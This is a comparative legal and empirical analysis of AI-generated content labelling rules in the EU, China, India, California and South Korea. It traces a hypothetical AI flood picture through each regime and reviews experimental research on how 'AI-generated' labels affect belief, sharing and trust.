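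Labelling may also have little effect on how many people watch. Some studies find that labels reduce engagement, but in Kuipers's collection the labelled TikTok videos had somewhat more views than the unlabelled ones. That may be because of the kind of video that gets a label rather than the label itself.

Snapchat penalises the AI content itself. Gupta reports that since August, Spotlight, Snapchat's feed of short videos, has not recommended fully AI-generated videos, though it can still recommend videos edited with Snapchat's own AI tools. The distinction between generating and editing may be sensible, but it also favours Snapchat's products. Unless detection is reliable, such a rule discourages voluntary labelling, because creators have good reason not to disclose AI use if they expect disclosure to remove their videos from recommendations.

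### When the platform adds the AI

A platform can usually say it didn't know how someone made a picture, but it can't claim ignorance when its own software rewrites a headline, summarises the news or alters a video. In those cases it also can't rely on the exclusion for companies that only distribute what others made. The Commission treats a very large platform as a deployer if it uses AI under its own authority for its own professional purposes, such as making marketing images. The platform can also be a provider if it builds an AI system into its service and meets the Act's definition.

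The simplest case is a platform's own creation tool that users operate themselves, such as TikTok's AI Alive, which *Governance of AI-Generated Content* gives as an example. If the platform is the provider, it must mark the output. The user must label a deep fake, but only when acting professionally. For a private user's video, then, Article 50 requires only a mark that people can't see. The platform could easily turn that mark into a visible label, since it made the video and is about to show it, but the Act doesn't require it to.

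Now suppose that E uses AI to shorten the headlines of articles in its feed, and "How a flood could reach the town hall" becomes "Flood reaches town hall". E is the deployer because it decided to use the AI. The Commission excludes short texts that don't materially communicate facts, opinions or knowledge, but this headline makes a factual claim, though a false one. E would therefore have to label it unless the editorial exemption applied. The exemption probably wouldn't apply, because a platform that rewrites thousands of headlines is unlikely to have had anyone check this one.

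E couldn't rely on the approval of D's editors, because the editorial exemption lapses when AI makes substantive changes after sign-off. D would have no obligation for a change it didn't make, but readers would see its name beside the incorrect headline and probably blame it. If Reed Smith is right that the marking duty doesn't cover short outputs, the headline would also be a rare case of text that needs a label but no mark.

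An AI summary of the day's flood reports, shown to everyone who opens E, is a clearer case. It resembles one of the Commission's examples, an unchecked summary of a town council story, and would need a label as well as the provider's mark. But E might instead write a slightly different summary for each user. The duty covers only published text, which the Commission defines as text that an indeterminate and fairly large number of people can read. A chatbot's answer to one person's question doesn't qualify. Unlike the chatbot's user, E's users would not have asked for the summaries, and millions of them would read much the same thing. An authority would therefore probably require a label, though E could use the wording to argue otherwise.

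Automatic improvements to video mostly need no disclosure. Rescaling, sharpening and limited stabilisation count as standard editing, even if E applies them to every upload. But if the same software substantially changed people's faces or altered their skin colour, its provider would have to mark the result, and E would also have to label it if viewers would wrongly take it for authentic footage. The uploader might never notice the change and might truthfully have declared that the video contained no AI.

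Dubbing makes it harder to tell who decided to use the AI. A translated transcript needs no mark, but realistic speech in a particular person's voice does. If E's software made the mayor appear to warn residents about floods in fluent Polish, the video would probably also be a deep fake, because the mayor never said those words. A professional creator who switched the dubbing on would be the deployer and would have to label the video. If E dubbed every video by default and let creators opt out, E would more plausibly be the deployer, since a creator who missed the setting would hardly have decided to use AI.

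## Laws that place duties on platforms

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, platform E doesn't have to look for a mark in the town hall picture or tell readers about one. China and India, by contrast, require platforms to find out whether AI made an upload. California will require large platforms to keep and show the records already in a file. South Korea's law is closer to the EU's and applies to the companies that offer AI.

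### Three levels of certainty in China

China issued its labelling rules in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September that year. They cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has an unofficial English translation, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

A company that runs a generation service must write a mark into the content's metadata, with its name or code and a reference number for the content. For the kinds of service listed in an earlier regulation on synthetic media, it must also add a visible label, which must stay in the file when a user downloads or exports it. The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them, although files lose metadata more easily than watermarks. According to OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, a mandatory national standard sets the details, including the width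 of the visible label on an image.

A platform that distributes content must check each upload and word its notice according to what it finds:

| What the platform finds | What its notice must tell users |
|---|---|
| A mark in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No mark, but the uploader declares AI use | The content might be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

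In all three cases the platform also adds its own name or code and a reference number to the metadata, so the next platform can read a mark even if the picture was first uploaded without one. Western platforms commonly strip such data after upload.

The Measures oddly require a weaker notice when an uploader declares AI use than when metadata indicates it, though the uploader often knows best whether AI was used. Presumably the drafters worried about mistaken or mischievous declarations. But the Measures don't require metadata to be signed, and anyone with an editing program can change an unsigned field. They deal with this by forbidding people to maliciously delete, alter, fabricate or conceal labels and marks, or to supply tools for doing so.

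Users must declare AI content when they post it, and the Measures make no exception for private individuals. The resident who made a fake flood for fun would have no duty to disclose it in the EU, but in China would have to use the platform's labelling function. App stores must also ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and, if it does, check the developer's labelling materials.

### The town hall picture in China

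Company B's tool would have to put a conspicuous label in the picture itself. If the freelancer doesn't want the label on an illustration for charity C's appeal, B may supply a copy without it on request. B's user agreement must first make clear that the freelancer is then responsible for the labelling, and B must keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

Suppose the freelancer takes the clean copy and doesn't tell C about the AI use, and C's designer exports the file without the metadata. Newspaper D then posts the picture on platform E. E finds no mark, and D doesn't declare the AI use because it doesn't know about it. That leaves only E's detection software. If the software flags the picture, readers learn that it is suspected of being AI-generated. Otherwise, they see what looks like an ordinary photograph of a flood.

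Readers would be much more likely to learn that the picture was AI-made if the freelancer had kept the labelled version. They could see B's label unless somebody had cropped it out. To use invented figures again, suppose that the visible label survives to E 60% of the time, the metadata survives 20% of the time, and E's detector catches 70% of AI pictures, all independently. All three would fail in 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 10%, of cases. The combined failure rate would be higher in practice because failures tend to coincide. For example, a picture desk that crops images probably also re-exports them. Still, the picture could be identified in other ways if one careless handover removed its label or metadata.

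### Enforcement in China

Chinese companies quickly introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) lists the AI firms DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and SenseTime and the platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu among the companies that did so.

By February 2026 Chinese regulators had acted against 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). In April the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, took action against three ByteDance services, CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026). The measures included inquiries, warnings and orders to fix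 the problem, and regulators also penalised individuals, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). All three services are mainly tools for making content, so the case is better evidence about duties at the source than about duties on distribution.

*Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) describes a smaller firm in Sichuan whose AI chat and image tool ran inside WeChat. The tool added neither visible labels nor metadata, and its exported files had no labels. The regulator ordered the tool offline. The firm had also skipped a compulsory security assessment, so the missing labels may not have been the only reason for the order.

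In May 2026 the CAC went further with short videos, requiring platforms to make uploaders choose one of six descriptions before posting: fictional or staged, AI-generated, marketing, reposted, personal opinion, or "no label needed", which doesn't appear on the video. About a month later, a reporter for the state broadcaster CCTV tested twelve platforms and found that ten required the choice (央视新闻, *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码*, 2026). The shopping site JD and Baidu's publishing service let the reporter post without it.

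One advantage of a compulsory choice over a toggle is that someone who picks "no label needed" for an AI video has made a false statement, whereas someone who leaves a toggle alone may have overlooked it. But an uploader who may pick only one of the six options could describe an AI-made advertisement as marketing and never mention the AI.

In about two months, platforms removed more than 241,000 short videos for breaking the labelling rules, acted against over 21,000 accounts, and corrected or added labels about 1.275 million times, roughly five for every removal, according to *短视频内容标注不规范？* (崔, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. These totals only partly measure AI disclosure, because the published cases mostly involve staged human drama, such as a delivery rider who posed as a destitute single father. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports 5.61 million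 items that regulators had removed by September in a broader campaign against AI misuse. That total is also only a partial measure, because the campaign covered violent content, impersonation and harm to minors as well.

These counts come from the regulator and state media, and they measure how often someone acted, not how much AI content goes unlabelled. China produced more than two billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025. An outside test using known AI files, like Indicator's tests of Western platforms, would be more useful than any of these totals.

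### Declarations that Indian platforms must check

On 10 February 2026, India amended its rules for online intermediaries, the legal category for services that handle other people's content. The changes took effect on 20 February, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content, takedown timelines reduced* (2026). Six days later, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Corrigenda* (2026), published in the official gazette, corrected a reference to another statute.

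The rules cover audio and visual content that AI created or altered and that appears real. They exclude routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work (LexisNexis, 2026). According to Chambers' *Government Notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026*, services within the rules must label such content prominently and attach permanent metadata or another technical record of provenance, including a unique identifier. They must not let users remove the label or the record.

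Platforms with more than five million users have additional duties. Before a post goes live, they must ask the poster whether the content is synthetic, verify the answer and label the content if AI made it, according to SCC Online's *IT Rules 2026 AI and Intermediary Compliance* (2026). If newspaper D posted the town hall picture in India, it would answer "no" in good faith, and platform E would have to verify that answer.

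How hard a platform has to try to identify AI content depends on the consequences of a mistake. Indian law shields platforms from liability for users' posts as long as they exercise due diligence. Mondaq's *MeitY Notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* says platforms risk this protection if they fail to act against unlawful synthetic content that they "knowingly permitted". Raghuvanshi's *Rules to Regulate AI-Generated Content Notified* describes a broader risk, in which platforms that fail to verify users' declarations about AI content could also lose protection. The narrower reading leaves a platform with a poor detector fairly safe, because it doesn't know what it missed, while the broader one gives it a strong reason to label anything doubtful.

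### Over-labelling and the surveillance of uploads

The first common objection to the broad reading is that platforms will put AI labels on genuine content to protect themselves. Suppose a missed AI picture costs a platform 20 times as much as a false label on a real one. The platform then does best to label every picture with more than a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of being AI-made. A real photograph of a flood could easily get a label, since dramatic pictures look suspicious.

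China's scheme partly addresses wrong labels through the word "suspected", which shows readers that the platform is guessing. The Measures also forbid improper labelling that harms other people's rights, but a photographer whose work was mislabelled would have to notice and complain. India's scheme excludes some harmless content, such as routine editing and design work, and lets platforms consider a file's nature, format and source when verifying it. Neither scheme stops an overcautious platform from setting its threshold for labelling too low.

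The second objection concerns surveillance. A platform that must check every declaration has to analyse every upload, including those from people who do not use AI. The mark can also help to identify a user. China's metadata names the service and numbers the content, and the service may be able to match that number to an account. Xinhua describes the invisible metadata as a means of "tracing responsibility". The Chinese regulator that oversees labelling also decides which posts are unlawful, so the metadata should worry dissidents more than fraudsters, who can use tools that add no mark. India's rules include a unique identifier and give platforms three hours, down from 36, to obey government or court orders to act on content.

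Defenders of such rules can fairly reply that large platforms already scan uploads for copyright infringement and child abuse images, so checking for AI is not much of a change. This reply answers the complaint about scanning better than the complaint about tracing. A law could require a mark that identifies the AI tool without a number that leads back to the user, but neither China nor India chose this approach.

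### California's act and its revisions

California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50, and the legislature has already rewritten much of it. The original, California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), also known as SB 942, dealt only with companies that produce AI systems. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed the start by seven months and added platforms, sites that host AI models, and makers of cameras and phones. On 30 September 2026 two more bills, SB 1000 and AB 2713, became law. SB 1000, which took effect at once, changed the duties at the source:

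| | Original act | Since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Producers of AI systems with over a million monthly visitors or users | Producers of any AI system the public can use in California |
| Mark | Required | Required, and must record whether AI created or altered the content |
| Visible label | Producer must offer users the option | No duty |
| Checking tool | Free detection tool | Free "disclosure verification tool", which another company may supply |
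| Licensee that disables the mark | Producer revokes the licence within 96 hours | Producer ends the licensee's authorisation or sends it a notice within 72 hours |

The act covers images, video and audio, so an AI-written article needs no mark in California.

The visible-label option lasted less than two months. SB 1000, as reproduced in CalMatters' bill database (2026), declares that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust. For instance, a picture might lose its visible label but keep its hidden mark. That is a reason to make the two agree, but it seems a weak reason to drop one of them. Lawsuits already filed over conduct that the new text permits cannot continue.

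Removing the user threshold matters more, because it extends the act to the small app makers that seldom marked their images in the 2025 audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court counted one violation a day, ignoring the act for a year would cost about $1.8 million, which would ruin a three-person firm but have little effect on a very large company.

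The act also treats company A differently from the way the EU does. It defines an AI system as an AI that can generate synthetic content, and refers to sites that offer a system's "model weights" for download. A model with no app around it therefore seems to count, and A would have to mark its output if the public could use the model. When A licenses the model to B, it must inform B of B's obligations. If A learns that B has disabled the mark, it must end B's authorisation or send B a notice. B then has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it and to report back, and if B does neither, A reports B to the state's Attorney General. But A has no duty to monitor its licensees, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) points out, so if it doesn't check on them, it will rarely have anything to report.

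From 1 January 2027, sites that host models for download must not knowingly offer models that don't mark their output. The EU's Guidelines don't apply to published models until somebody builds a system on them, so this could become the stricter rule for open models. It is unclear how the rule will work, because the code that adds the mark is often separate from the model and users can delete it.

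### What large platforms must do from 2027

The platform duties also begin on 1 January 2027. They apply to social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. AB 2713 settled the final wording, which CalMatters also reproduces. A platform must:

- detect whether provenance data accompanies the content it distributes
- show users whether that data identifies the content as AI-made, substantially altered by AI, or captured by a camera or similar device, and name the system or device
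- let users inspect the data, on the platform, through a link or by download
- not knowingly strip the data, as far as is technically feasible, from content that people upload, view or download there.

The last point affects a common practice. From January, LinkedIn, for example, will need a technical reason to remove Content Credentials from the pictures it shows. If a platform offers the data for download, it must use a format that people can't easily attach to unrelated content. Otherwise someone could take the record of a genuine photograph and attach it to a fake.

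Platforms are allowed to ignore data that doesn't follow a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. C2PA's records should qualify, and the IPTC's metadata code for AI images probably does too. If both do, Instagram and LinkedIn would each have to read the format it now misses. A watermark that only its maker can read probably doesn't qualify.

California also expects platforms to recognise real photographs. Devices first produced for sale in the state from 2028 must by default record the maker, the model and the time of capture, and let users choose whether to include the record. According to an analysis quoted by LexBlog, device manufacturers account for much less content, but there are few of them and "enforcement becomes more feasible". California State Assembly (2026) describes the plan as labelling all AI content "fake" and much real content "real", then displaying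 both labels prominently. Consumer Reports' *California Governor signs key artificial intelligence transparency bill into law* (2025) similarly welcomed AB 853 for helping people know what is real. Both overstate what the labels can show, since an honest AI illustration isn't a fake and a real photograph can still mislead.

### The town hall picture in California

B must put a mark in the picture that names B and its tool, gives the time, and is extraordinarily difficult to remove. After that, nobody has a duty until the picture reaches platform E. The freelancer doesn't have to tell the charity that AI was involved, and neither the charity nor the newspaper has to add a label or keep B's mark.

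In 2027, E would check the picture for provenance data. If B had relied on metadata and the designer's software had removed it, E would find nothing and wouldn't have to question D or run a detector. B might then be in breach, since ordinary metadata is easy to remove. If B had also embedded a watermark that leads to a stored copy of the record, E would arguably have to retrieve the copy, provided that the watermark follows a recognised standard. This is because the statute covers data "associated with" the content as well as data inside it. Readers would then see B's name and learn that the flood was AI-generated.

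China's rules would probably catch more such pictures, because platforms there must also use declarations and detection. California's rules would produce far fewer false labels, because E only repeats what a record contains. They also protect privacy better, since the verification tool may not reveal anyone's personal information without their express consent, and E needn't keep or display any. But B's mark must still include a unique identifier, so if B keeps records of its users, a court order might link the picture to the freelancer.

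### The compelled-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, so a platform could argue that a mandatory AI notice forces it to comment on somebody else's picture.

Courts review some disclosure requirements more leniently. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed states to require purely factual and uncontroversial information about the services offered, if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. Most of the dispute over AI labels is about whether they meet that description. The label "An AI tool generated this image" is factual, but whether a label is uncontroversial may depend on the case. An artist who used AI to remove a lamp post could object to "altered by AI". A platform's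 label also describes a user's post, whereas the disclosure in *Zauderer* concerned the lawyer's own fees.

Two current lawsuits over other Californian laws raise a similar question. The trade group NetChoice is challenging a requirement that social networks display mental health warnings. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* quotes its argument that the state may not force services to "act as a mouthpiece". In the other suit, xAI is challenging a law that requires disclosure of what went into training an AI model. A district court refused to block the law, and California has asked the appeals court to uphold that decision, citing "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

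The platform duty looks easier to defend than the health warning. The state writes the warning and takes a side in a debate about harm, whereas a provenance notice repeats what is recorded in the file. California's AI Transparency Act also doesn't require creators, including satirists, to disclose anything, although their AI tool will mark the file and a platform may show the mark. The lack of a duty on creators matters because in *Kohls v. Bonta* a federal judge in 2024 blocked most of a California law on deceptive election content, partly because its large compulsory label would have ruined a parody video.

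A Chinese-style duty would be much more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because a platform that must label a user's photograph "suspected" AI has to publish a guess about whether someone else's work is authentic. That may be part of why California only requires platforms to read records. A rule for advertisements should be fairly safe, since advertisers would be disclosing facts about their own commercial messages. Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'* reports that California adopted such a rule in September 2026, requiring advertisements to disclose AI-generated performers.

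### Where South Korea leaves platforms

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, places its transparency duties on businesses that offer products or services using AI. Article 31 requires them to tell users in advance that a service runs on generative AI, to indicate that its output is AI-generated, and to make this clear to people when the output is hard to distinguish from reality. For other output, a machine-readable mark can be enough if the user also receives a notice.

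Article 31 doesn't apply to a platform that only hosts what others post, because such a platform doesn't offer generative AI. E would have duties only for its own AI tools, and people who use a tool and then post the result have no duties under the Act. The highest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised at least a year without fines. For the town hall picture, the Korean result is close to the EU's, except that company B would have to label the picture visibly from the start because the flood looks real. No one after B would have to keep that label.

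### The five jurisdictions compared

In the table, "verify" means checking a file for marks or checking what an uploader declared, and "preserve" means not removing marks or labels.

| Actor | EU | China | India | California | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that only supplies a model | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Mark, if the public can use the model | Nothing |
| Company offering an AI tool | Mark | Mark, label | Mark, label | Mark | Mark or label; label if realistic |
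| Professional user | Label deep fakes and some text | Label | Nothing | Nothing, except AI performers in advertisements | Nothing |
| Private uploader | Nothing | Label | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Publisher that reprints a picture | Nothing | Label, when posting on a platform | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Platform | Nothing under Article 50 | Verify, label, mark | Verify, label, preserve | Verify, label, preserve (from 2027) | Nothing |
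| App store or model-hosting site | Nothing | Verify (app stores) | Nothing | Exclude models known to add no mark (from 2027) | Nothing |

Although the Indian entries include users, the rules there address platforms. Large platforms must ask uploaders for a declaration, and the platforms themselves risk losing their legal protection.

The publisher's row is nearly empty. Four of the five laws would let newspaper D reprint the town hall picture without mentioning AI. China requires D to declare AI content when it posts on a platform, but D can't do this if it doesn't know that AI was involved. If D's picture desk cropped out a label B had added, only the Chinese ban on deleting labels might apply, and only if the desk had acted maliciously.

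## How AI labels change what people believe

Suppose one of these laws works as intended, and a reader on platform E sees the picture of the flooded town hall labeled "AI-generated". The reader now knows that AI made the picture. But lawmakers also want to prevent deception, and the reader is still deceived unless they conclude that the town hall didn't flood. The label might also lead the reader to doubt newspaper D's article beside the picture, even if it is accurate.

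Researchers study the effects of AI labels by randomly choosing who sees a post with a label and who sees it without one, then comparing the two groups' answers. Some researchers ask whether an event happened or a text is accurate, while others ask whether people would share a post or whether it changed their minds. A label can affect one of these answers without affecting the others.

### Labels on misleading pictures

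In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in October and December 2023. Each person saw one social media post containing an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had already flagged as misleading. Some saw it without a label, and others saw one of several labels in a small banner below the image. Participants said how likely they were to share or like the post, did an unrelated task as a distraction, and then rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

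In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 56% of people who saw no label believed the claim more than the average person who saw the label did, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

The same label had even less effect on people's stated willingness to share the picture, which fell by 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second. Either drop could be due to chance. People may share a picture because it is funny or strange, whether or not they believe it.

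Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan's *Implied Authenticity Effect?* used a setting closer to a real feed. In April 2025, 877 German Instagram users saw twelve posts, six with AI-made or AI-altered images and six with genuine news photographs. One group saw no labels, while the other two saw labels on three of the six AI images, chosen at random. The labels said "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. After each post, participants said whether the event in the picture had really taken place.

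Both labels lowered that belief by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations for "AI-generated" and 0.28 for "Misleading". These drops are nearly twice the 0.14 that Wittenberg and colleagues found for the same words in their first experiment, though the margins of error overlap. The country, the eighteen months between the two experiments or the presence of genuine photographs might explain the difference.

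Some experiments did not find that people drew this conclusion about the event. *It Works When It Works* found that labels on political images led people to think humans had been less involved in making an image, but did not change how true people thought it was or whether they meant to engage with it. *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* found that labeling an AI-generated video made it seem less authentic but did not directly change trust or willingness to share. Labels seem to convey fairly well that AI was involved, but they less reliably change what people conclude from it.

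### The words on the label

Wittenberg and colleagues distinguish process labels, which describe how content was made, from harm labels, which warn that it could mislead. In their first experiment, the label "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations, about twice as much as "AI-Generated". A "False" label that mentioned fact-checkers lowered it by 0.23, though the difference from "AI-Generated" could be due to chance. The three labels that didn't mention AI also made people less willing to share the post.

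The second experiment combined the two kinds of message in one label, which warned that an AI-generated image could mislead people. This label lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, no more than the two separate effects added together. People also said that the labels naming AI helped them most to understand how the image was made.

Pawelczyk and colleagues found no difference between their two labels, but the comparison was weaker than it looks because the text under "Misleading" also told people that the post contained AI-generated media.

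A warning that content is misleading therefore seems to protect people somewhat better, but it takes more work to apply. Platform E's software could add "AI-generated" to the town hall picture as soon as it found company B's mark. Before E could add "misleading", someone would have to check whether the town hall had flooded. The EU's icons indicate how content was made, as will the notices that California will require from platforms.

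Adding detail to labels seems to help less. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) reports an experiment in which 105 people saw AI images with basic, moderate or very detailed labels. Participants found the more detailed labels more transparent, but the detail did not affect how inclined they were to engage with the posts. The stated reason for using AI may matter more. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study by Li and Lu found that people responded better to a generated news image when told it protected somebody's privacy than when told it saved money. Even so, generated images lowered trust in the news organisation compared with photographs.

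### True claims beside AI pictures

Every post in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues was misleading, so any drop in belief was an improvement. On real platforms, AI pictures also illustrate true claims. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) therefore varied both whether the picture was AI-generated and whether the claim was true. In April 2025, 1,354 people from the United States and the EU each read 24 posts and said whether they believed each claim. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on all the AI images, and a third saw some wrong or missing labels. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that saw none.

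| Picture | Claim | Example | Correct answers when labels were present |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | A migrant mob stormed a hospital in Birmingham | More |
| AI-generated | True | Lady Gaga will appear in the second season of *Wednesday* | Fewer |
| Human-made | False | Somebody saw an unknown species in Chernobyl | Fewer |
| Human-made | True | Somebody tried to save ballots from arson | No clear change |

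The improvement in the first row was small. People correctly rejected a false claim with an AI picture 84.9% of the time if the picture had a label and 82.1% of the time if it didn't. Across all the posts, the groups that saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than the group that saw none, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people took a label as a sign that the claim was false, and tended to take its absence as a sign that the claim was true. The team had considered a better outcome, in which the presence of labels makes people think harder about every claim, but their results fit the simpler habit. The second row is the least natural part of the experiment, because the team couldn't find enough true claims with AI pictures and had to rewrite the captions of false posts. But *The Unintended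 Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar result from two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Labels lowered belief in the posts and willingness to share them even when the claims were true.

A label on the town hall picture could therefore make D's readers doubt the flood, as they should, but also the accurate figures in the article beside it. D could avoid casting doubt on the figures by printing a photograph instead.

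### Labels on text

The penalty for accurate content matters more for text, because an AI-written article about a real flood can be correct in every detail. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, people saw 16 headlines, half of them true, and rated either their accuracy or their own willingness to share them. Some headlines were originals, and others were ChatGPT's versions, written from the same articles. Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, whether it was true or false and whoever had written it. Labelling false headlines as "False" lowered ratings by 9.33 points. Without labels, people rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the originals, so the writing can't explain the penalty.

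Most of these experiments recruit volunteers from online panels. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a panel recruited from a random sample of British addresses, which makes its results a better guide to the general public. In mid-2024, 3,861 people read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence attributing it to ChatGPT. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on concern about misinformation online.

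*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans gave their views on a little-discussed policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes, before and after reading an AI-written message in favour of it. The message was labelled as written by an expert AI model or by a human policy expert, or had no label. On average the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a margin of error from −1.73 to 1.96. Even at the bottom of that range, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the message's effect.

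Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed that AI had written the message, compared with 31% of those who saw no label. So most people noticed and believed the label, but they found the message no less convincing than the others did and rated its accuracy about the same.

Small or absent effects like these are common for text. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* compared 383 people who read texts marked as AI-produced with 391 who saw no source. It found very small differences in trust, interest and willingness to share, all of which could be due to chance. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a review of 47 studies of journalism, found 28 that reported how naming AI as the author affected credibility. Most found no effect or one that depended on circumstances.

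In the most worrying result, from an experiment in China, an AI label made correct posts less credible and false posts more credible. In spring 2024, 433 people each rated the credibility of eight AI-written science posts in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were correct and four repeated rumours that a Chinese science body had debunked. Some posts had a red notice at the top saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice lowered the credibility of correct posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

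The researchers suggest that many Chinese readers associate AI with objectivity, and that this makes false claims that sound factual more believable. Another possible explanation is that the notice simply made people less sure of their own judgement. The team had chosen correct posts that a test group found believable and false posts that it found doubtful, so less confident readers would rate both closer to the middle of the scale, producing the same pattern.

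### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how pictures and arguments persuade. A realistic picture is evidence that something happened, but it loses most of its value as evidence once people learn that AI made it. An argument for paying student athletes rests on reasons that readers can weigh for themselves, whoever wrote them. Gallegos and colleagues note that their messages were factual and logical, and that they had corrected the errors. They expect labels might do more damage to AI messages that rely on a personal style. Charity C might therefore lose little by labelling the text of its appeal and more by labelling the picture.

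The effect of a label also depends on how much work people think the AI did. In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi told some participants that "AI-generated" meant AI had improved the clarity and style of the text, others that it had written a first draft, and others that it had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label made people sceptical only when it came with the last definition or with none. Without a definition, people seem to assume that no human was involved, which supports the publishers' complaint that a short label can mislead.

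Wang and colleagues found that the label's penalty for accuracy was 0.16 points smaller among the half of participants who first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI. The team had expected the explanation to make the label more damaging. Given the average penalty of 0.163, this works out at roughly 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. Unfamiliarity may have caused much of the original penalty, in which case the penalty should shrink as more people use AI. The wording used by Gallegos and colleagues, "expert AI model", may also have reassured people in a way that "AI-generated" alone would not.

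A drop in belief is good if the post describes an invented riot at a hospital, but bad if it gives a real storm warning. An experiment that uses only false posts will therefore make labels look better than one that mixes true and false posts, even if people react to the label in the same way.

### What happens to content without a label

Labels can also change how people see unlabelled content. If readers scroll past several pictures labelled "AI-generated" and then see one without a label, they may reason that the platform would have labelled it if AI had made it. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect. The idea comes from Pennycook and colleagues (2020), who found that putting fact-checkers' warnings on some headlines made people believe the others slightly more.

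Labelling some content can change how people judge unlabelled content. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this by comparing ratings of unlabelled pictures. People who had labels in their feed rated these pictures 0.019 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.057 standard deviations), about a fifth of the size of the direct effect on labelled pictures. In the headline experiments by Pennycook and colleagues, the effect on unlabelled headlines was about a third as large as the direct effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that labelling only some content made the rest seem more authentic.

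Other evidence for the effect is weaker. Altay and Gilardi did not find it for headlines. *It Works When It Works* found a total effect close to zero, which it attributes to two opposite effects. Seeing labelled images made later unlabelled ones seem more authentic, but it also made people more suspicious of images in general. Which effect is larger may depend on how many labels people see and how they interpret them, so it could differ between platforms.

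Pawelczyk and colleagues found that when other pictures had AI labels, belief in unlabelled genuine photographs rose clearly, by 0.024. Belief in unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011, which could be chance, but the sample was too small to show that the two rises differ. More belief in genuine photographs is often a benefit, but a genuine photograph can have a false caption. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people believed false claims with human-made pictures more often when labels were present. A photograph of a flood in one town, published as if it showed another, could become more convincing because other posts had AI labels.

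Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest weighing the benefit of labels against the added belief in unlabelled pictures for a given level of coverage, and their figures allow a rough estimate. A label lowers belief in a fake by about 0.091, and the presence of labels raises belief in an unlabelled picture by about 0.019. If platforms label a share *c* of all fakes, average belief in fakes changes by −0.091 × *c* + 0.019 × (1 − *c*), which is a reduction when *c* is above about 17%. At the 33% that Rijsbosch and colleagues found for deep fakes, average belief would fall by about 0.017, about a fifth of the 0.091 reduction if every fake had a label.

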